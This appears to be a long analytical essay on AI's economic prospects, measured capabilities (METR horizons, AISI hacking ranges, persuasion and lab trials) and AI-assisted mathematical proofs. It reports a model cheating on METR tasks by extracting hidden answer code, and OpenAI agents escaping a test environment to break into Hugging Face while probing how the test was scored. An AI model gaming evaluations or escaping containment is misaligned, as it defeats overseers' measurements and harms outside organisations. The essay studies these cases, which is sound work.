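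Computers show how weak links limit productivity. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have across US business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people are 13% richer in 2060 than they would be without the acceleration. This gain was 19% in an earlier draft. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is much faster, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks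 always need people. In updated figures Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this faster case reaches 13% a year by about 2040.

These forecasts rest on weak data about past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, and call this their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

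Other economists expect even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist interprets Jones's work as showing that the effects on total growth may look modest for a couple of decades. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) observes that the two camps disagree largely about how much weak links matter.

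### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of idea-production equation but reach a much more dramatic conclusion. They argue that once AI does about as much research as people do, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Human research effort | Grows 4% a year |
| Efficiency of running AI | Improves 10 times a year |
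| Compute for running AI | Grows 2.5 times a year |
| AI research effort, on these trends | Grows 25 times a year |
| Growth in total effort needed for a century in a decade | About 600 times over the decade |
| AI research effort in the decade after it matches human effort, conservative case | Grows 5 times a year, or about 10 million times in all |
| The same, aggressive case | Grows 25 times a year, or about 100 trillion times in all |

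In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and there is no software feedback loop. Research effort still grows thousands of times more than the calculation requires.

A simple version of the calculation gives a similar requirement. If $\lambda$ is 1, progress depends only on the total amount of research. A century in which effort grows 4% a year contains as much research as about 1,260 years at today's level. To fit that into a decade, effort would have to almost double every year, ending about 850 times as high as it is now. If crowding lowered $\lambda$ to 0.5, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold. That is still far below 10 million, so neither crowding nor moderate errors in the growth rates would overturn the conclusion. The inputs are uncertain, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of training compute at about 4.5 times a year,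 but report that it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times.

The need for experiments, which Amodei also names as a limit, is a much bigger problem for the argument. Suppose thinking and physical work each make up half the cost of research, and only the thinking grows, by a factor of 10 million. If $\sigma$ is 1, total research effort grows by a factor of about 3,000, which is enough if crowding is mild. If $\sigma$ is 0.75, it grows by a factor of only about 8, and at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, it grows by about 35% and then stops. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how far thinking can replace experiments.

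MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI reasoning can replace many physical experiments. AI researchers could re-use old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. People could move into laboratory jobs, and robots could later take these over. To account for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the research effort required by ten, but they don't derive this number from data on how laboratories work.

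They also point out that average progress across fields could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics did not advance, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. This makes the prediction easier to fulfil but less impressive, because a century of progress in mathematics would not cure many patients or build many factories.

### Robots that build robots

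MacAskill and Moorhouse treat manufacturing separately because new designs still have to be built. In the past, extra machines became less useful once there were too few people to operate them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all human labour, machines could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the power stations and factories they need. The industrial base would then grow without more workers, which they call an industrial explosion.

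They see control and cost as the main barriers for general-purpose robots. They compare today's robots to an extremely drunk person, but expect better AI to improve their control and mass production to make them cheaper. The price of solar power per watt, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

The speed of an industrial explosion would depend on how much of their output the machines put back into building machines. If machines do all the work, the stock of machines grows at the rate

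$$g = iB - \delta$$

where $i$ is the share of output that goes into new machines, $B$ is annual output per unit of machinery, and $\delta$ is the share that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy are $i = 0.2$, $B = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which give growth of only 3% a year. If the economy invested 60% of its output, the stock would grow 19% a year and double about every four years. If machines also became twice as productive, it would grow 43% a year and double about every two years. So robots that can build robots are not enough for an explosion. They also have to be highly productive, and their owners have to reinvest most of what they make.

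In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation also leads to explosive growth. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. When machines improve at the rate typical of US business, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so decades of growth statistics might not be enough to tell them apart.

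### Output and control

None of these models shows who would control the output. An economy growing 30% a year could produce the same total whether it consisted of thousands of competing firms or belonged to one company. The models do show that a head start can give a larger advantage when growth is faster. If research effort grows 25-fold a year, a developer six months ahead of its rival has five times the rival's research effort, compared with only 2% more if effort grows 4% a year.

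GDP is also a poor measure of "power over" other people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, infinite software would make the world only about 2% richer, yet whoever owned that software might be able to break into almost any computer system. Jones warns that weak links can speed up AI's harms even while they delay its benefits. An economy must improve nearly all its weak links to grow much faster, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

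## Controlled tests of what AI systems can do

The economic models assume an AI that can do a researcher's job. Controlled tests help show how close existing systems come to that, and whether they have other abilities that would bring power, such as hacking and persuasion. In these tests, the AI attempts a set task under known conditions, and the testers compare its result with people's results or with a fixed standard of success.

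### The length of task an AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of how much an AI can do on its own is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. A simple form of the curve is

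$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take less than five minutes. Anyone who needs reliable work would care most about the last figure. METR doesn't report it, because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

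An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 8 hours, and AIs usually finish them several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job. The professionals come to each task with no background, so a "2-hour" task is one that would take a new employee 2 hours. The tasks also have clear answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that AIs do worse on messier ones. Even on suitable tasks, AIs succeed inconsistently. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

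The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The trend doesn't seem to depend much on the exact choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

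But one doubling of the time horizon can be much harder than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range may be due more to the scale than to improvement in the models.

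The newest values are unreliable for two reasons. First, METR has too few long tasks, and warns that it can't properly measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, its limit could be anywhere above the longest one. Second, the newest models cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts its cheating attempts.

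| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

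METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also say in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Hacking without defenders

AISI uses the same kind of measure for hacking, with self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It sets the success threshold at 80% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so that results stay comparable over time.

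In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon would grow nearly threefold each year, and at the second nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Both models also came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

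AISI also runs a harder test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first AI to complete it. By May a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

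Each model made only ten attempts, so the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. It is more impressive that either model finished at all. An attacker with one try at each of 32 independent steps would have to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time to complete the whole attack 60% of the time. A model that can go back and try again can be less accurate at each step, but it has to detect its mistakes.

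The main weakness of the test is that nobody was defending the networks. They were also small, and the AI started with access to them. A long attack gives defenders many chances to stop it. If they had a 5% chance of catching and removing the attacker at each step, even an attacker who never made a mistake would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time. AISI says that its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to future tests. On the other hand, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for the simulated attack and thinks the models would probably have done better with more, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

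### Research with and without a clear answer

How well AI systems do at research depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI agents look for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, without making it much less capable. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so there were clear measures of success. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks.

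The agents' best methods beat the humans' methods. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they were not specific to one test. Starting the agents with human ideas did not help them.

The setup favours the agents, though. The humans submitted one-shot methods, whereas the headline result is for the agents' best method. Eight hours is also very little time for research. The experiment is good evidence that AI can search for improvements cheaply when its progress is scored, but it doesn't show that the agents are better researchers in general.

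Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a proof is either right or wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AIs on 68 problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the collection, chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. According to Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, a person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. The AI must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

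Five AIs attempted the problems with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The score is low partly because the problems are hard. No human had solved any of them, and few mathematicians could solve even one in the working time that $300 would buy. The selection also lowers the score, because any problem that an AI had solved before August was no longer open. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to make claims about AI's ability to solve such problems more rigorous, since the earlier successes did not come from a fixed set of problems with a fixed budget.

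AI does much worse on open questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both.

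Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. But METR found something similar when its new tasks asked models to design tests of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a plausible reason. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right.

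*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is vague and hard to supervise, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs would notice. This could happen even if the AIs were honest and did their best. The Fellows' experiment doesn't answer this argument, because it covered only failures that people already know how to measure.

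The same divide appears when companies use AI for their own research. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are internal estimates, not results of a controlled experiment, but they are a useful check on the tests because a model with an 11-hour horizon should complete more than half of tasks that take less than eight hours.

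Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the two kinds of figure don't match, and METR has warned against reading its horizons this way. But OpenAI's success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, so progress on the real tasks has also been rapid, though from a lower starting point.

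### Persuading strangers

An AI that can persuade people gains "power over" them even if it owns nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

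| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

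The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research beforehand. Many later returned for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

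The AI won through speed and volume, as Karnofsky's army of ordinary AI workers would, rather than through better arguments. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones because participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

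The fourth experiment measured donations as well as opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. But they were writing about acts against people's own interests, and giving a few pence to charity is hardly against anyone's interests. They would also want to compare AI with people who use AI, but the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. A canvasser who could send an AI's arguments under her own name might do as well as the AI.

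The effects on opinions mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A new donation test about four and a half months after the fourth experiment found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

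The setting also helped the AI. Participants were paid to take part and did not already know the persuader, and nobody argued for the other side. A voter in a real election can stop reading, ask a friend or hear from the rival campaign, which may have the same AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people carry out laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

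Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which was the main measure, and the difference was not significant. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

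The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. By the formula for clinical trials given earlier, it would take about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make most novices competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a substantial increase in the small number who succeed. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what people could do with current ones.

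AISI got a more worrying result for planning, an earlier stage of the work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The two findings can both be true, because a person can have a good plan and still lack the skill to follow it. But Transformer also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to AISI's internal studies, so lack of skill may be less of an obstacle than the trial suggests.

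### Why success in a test is not yet power

All these tests are short compared with the time it takes to gain power. The conversations lasted minutes, AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and the agents in the NeurIPS test had six days. Cortés needed about two years to conquer Mexico. A strategy that takes years has to keep working despite unforeseen changes, and an AI that does well for a day might still lose track of its aim or fail to notice that the aim no longer makes sense.

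The testers also choose the goal and supply the means. AISI told the models which network to attack and gave them a way in. Hackenburg and colleagues found the audience, and the agents in the research tests got free computing. Outside a test, someone has to find the money, staff and access, and decide what is worth doing, which is the kind of judgement AI was weakest at in the research tests. These results are therefore a better guide to what a company or government could do with AI than to what an AI could do alone.

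The biggest weakness of controlled tests is that most have no opponent who adapts. Chess is an exception, but its rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. In war or politics, people hide their plans, form alliances and change the rules when they are losing. Forecasting is a fairer test of how well an AI understands such situations, because nobody can look up the answer in advance. The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI on the Forecasting Research Institute's ratings.

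Some tests underestimate what AI can do. AISI's token limit holds the best models back, and a trial with people can take so long that newer models come out before the results do. Models also reach the maximum score on tests quickly, so a perfect score on the hardest tasks may hide a large further improvement.

AI is already superhuman at a few things that would help someone gain power. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it was better than any group of people at changing strangers' opinions in a short text conversation. It has solved a few mathematical problems that no one who tried had been able to solve. AI may also be better than most researchers at finding improvements when a computer can score each attempt, though a fair contest would give the researchers more time and more attempts. It can complete nearly all of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, but AISI didn't rank it against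 the best human hackers.

AI is not yet superhuman at choosing and answering open research questions, designing useful tests, or judging philosophical arguments. None of the experiments described here tested whether an AI could defeat an alert security team, win a long political campaign against a rival with its own AI, or build up an organisation while others tried to stop it. Nor has anyone tested an AI against a whole research field, as Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence would require.

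## What AI in use has changed, and who controls it

Outside controlled tests, AI has had its most striking successes in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known claim in geometry. On 20 November that year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

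Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

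The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, then for any $x$ above about 2,700, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, by less than

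$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million, or 0.003%. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and had published hundreds of papers on its consequences. The proof therefore makes many of those consequences certain, but it gives engineers little that they couldn't already use.

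Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

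### Which results hold up

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean instead of an ordinary paper, more than any person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why a computer check is still good evidence. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Unlike a language model, it works by strict rules. People have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

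Lean's users checked the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

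The third check matters because a valid Lean proof can prove something other than what people think it does. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, shows how this can cause confusion. The problem is whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof in September, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

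OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher because experts had read few of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute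 of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

| Result | Announced by | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with a specially designed outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof probably sound, but it doesn't match the paper |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, 6 October | About 42% of main results have Lean proofs; three manuscripts withdrawn |
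| Yang–Mills theory (existence) | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Several independent checkers accept the Lean proof; no complete explanation in words |
| Navier–Stokes, without the outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Claimed, with less outside checking than the Riemann proof |

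Judging the OpenAI release also requires knowing how many problems the model attempted. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000. If each group of results answered one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. That rate isn't comparable to the 3% of FrontierMath Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, because OpenAI chose its own problems and counted partial progress. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too.

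### Solved but not yet understood

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Mathematicians prize such problems mainly because solving them usually requires new ideas that help elsewhere, and a proof nobody can follow doesn't provide those ideas.

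This difficulty may be temporary. Alpöge had deliberately made his proof much longer than necessary, and he later admitted that his claim of 250,000 pages was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at 60,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to elliptic curves. His guide still relies on the code for a central part of the reasoning.

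AI may also build on results before people understand them. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and nobody has yet confirmed that they are stated correctly. If people can check such work only by computer, they will depend on AI to explain it and to decide what to try next.

### Who deserves the credit

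If AI only completed what people had nearly finished, its successes would be weaker evidence of what intelligence can do. Alpöge and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI heard that rivals were close and decided to work on the problem itself. Buckmaster says OpenAI reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge were taking. They also accused the company of using their data, because they had worked with its software. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

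If Buckmaster is right about the route, the episode is less impressive as a discovery but more worrying as an example of power. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and the company reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work. Once a company with these resources learns which problem is nearly solved, it can finish the solution first.

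The October manuscripts may be better evidence of originality. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. Certain questions were so specialised that some mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI could have thought of them, and suspect the model chose them. If so, AI is better at finding worthwhile questions than the controlled tests suggested, at least in mathematics. But outsiders can't confirm any of this. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model.

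A few hours after Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Several people then used AI to find possible problems in it, so it isn't yet clear whether mathematicians had also proved the hypothesis without AI.

### From mathematics to the rest of the world

After a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove it. The actual proof needed nothing on that scale. The newsletter *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might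 struggle to plan a wedding.

The two companies' next target is disease. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, and in October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, which develops AI agents to manage drug development. Amodei predicts that cancer and Alzheimer's disease will be things of the past in less than a decade. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that progress on problems whose answers a computer can check doesn't carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports both views.

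LeCun is right that the mathematical results can't settle the matter. Lean could check the Riemann proof in a day, but no program can certify that a cancer drug works. There are also disputes over credit in biology, including one over an enzyme discovery announced in September 2026.

Some of the new mathematics could eventually affect AI itself. Computers train and run AI models largely by multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The basic method needs a billion multiplications for two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. In October OpenAI presented a more efficient method developed with AI, and in November it claimed to have proved that no faster one exists in the kind of computation it studied. *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, calls this a theoretical achievement that isn't expected to cut computing costs soon. A method that needs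 fewer steps for enormous tables can still be slower at the sizes computers handle in practice.

### More activity than results

AI has increased the amount of work people do much more than the amount they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before.

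A bottleneck could account for this gap by itself. Suppose that coding takes up a share $s$ of the work on a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when $s$ is about 36%. So if programmers spend a little over a third of their time coding and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing, we should expect about 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by just 56%.

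Other explanations are possible. AI makes it easier to start projects, so people may start more and abandon more. The extra code might be longer than necessary, as Alpöge's was, or each release might contain more than it used to, so a count of releases would understate the gain. Which explanation is right matters for the future, because better AI could relieve a bottleneck in testing or review but wouldn't create customers for software that nobody wants.

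AI's effect on company profits lags even further behind. McKinsey found in August 2026 that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their profits was flat. This could mean that AI isn't yet very useful to most firms, or that they haven't reorganised their work around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion would predict. Competition could also be the cause, since firms that all cut their costs by the same amount may have to lower their prices, which passes the benefit to customers. The measure is also crude. It counts only whether a firm reports an effect, so it would miss a gain that grew from 1% of profits to 10%.

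Human attention is a similar bottleneck in mathematics. OpenAI's average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372 groups. An expert who needed two weeks to read each of the 722 manuscripts properly would take about 28 years to read them all. The Association for Human Mathematics called the mass release a display of power rather than scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

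### Agents in other people's systems

AI agents have also affected the world in ways nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The incident is evidence that large numbers of AI agents can work together against a real organisation without being told to. Karnofsky assumes this in his argument, and the controlled hacking tests didn't examine it. OpenAI also took about a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.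 But breaking into a company's systems is much easier than running the company or keeping control of it. The agents gained no lasting control over money or people, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

### Who can use the strongest systems

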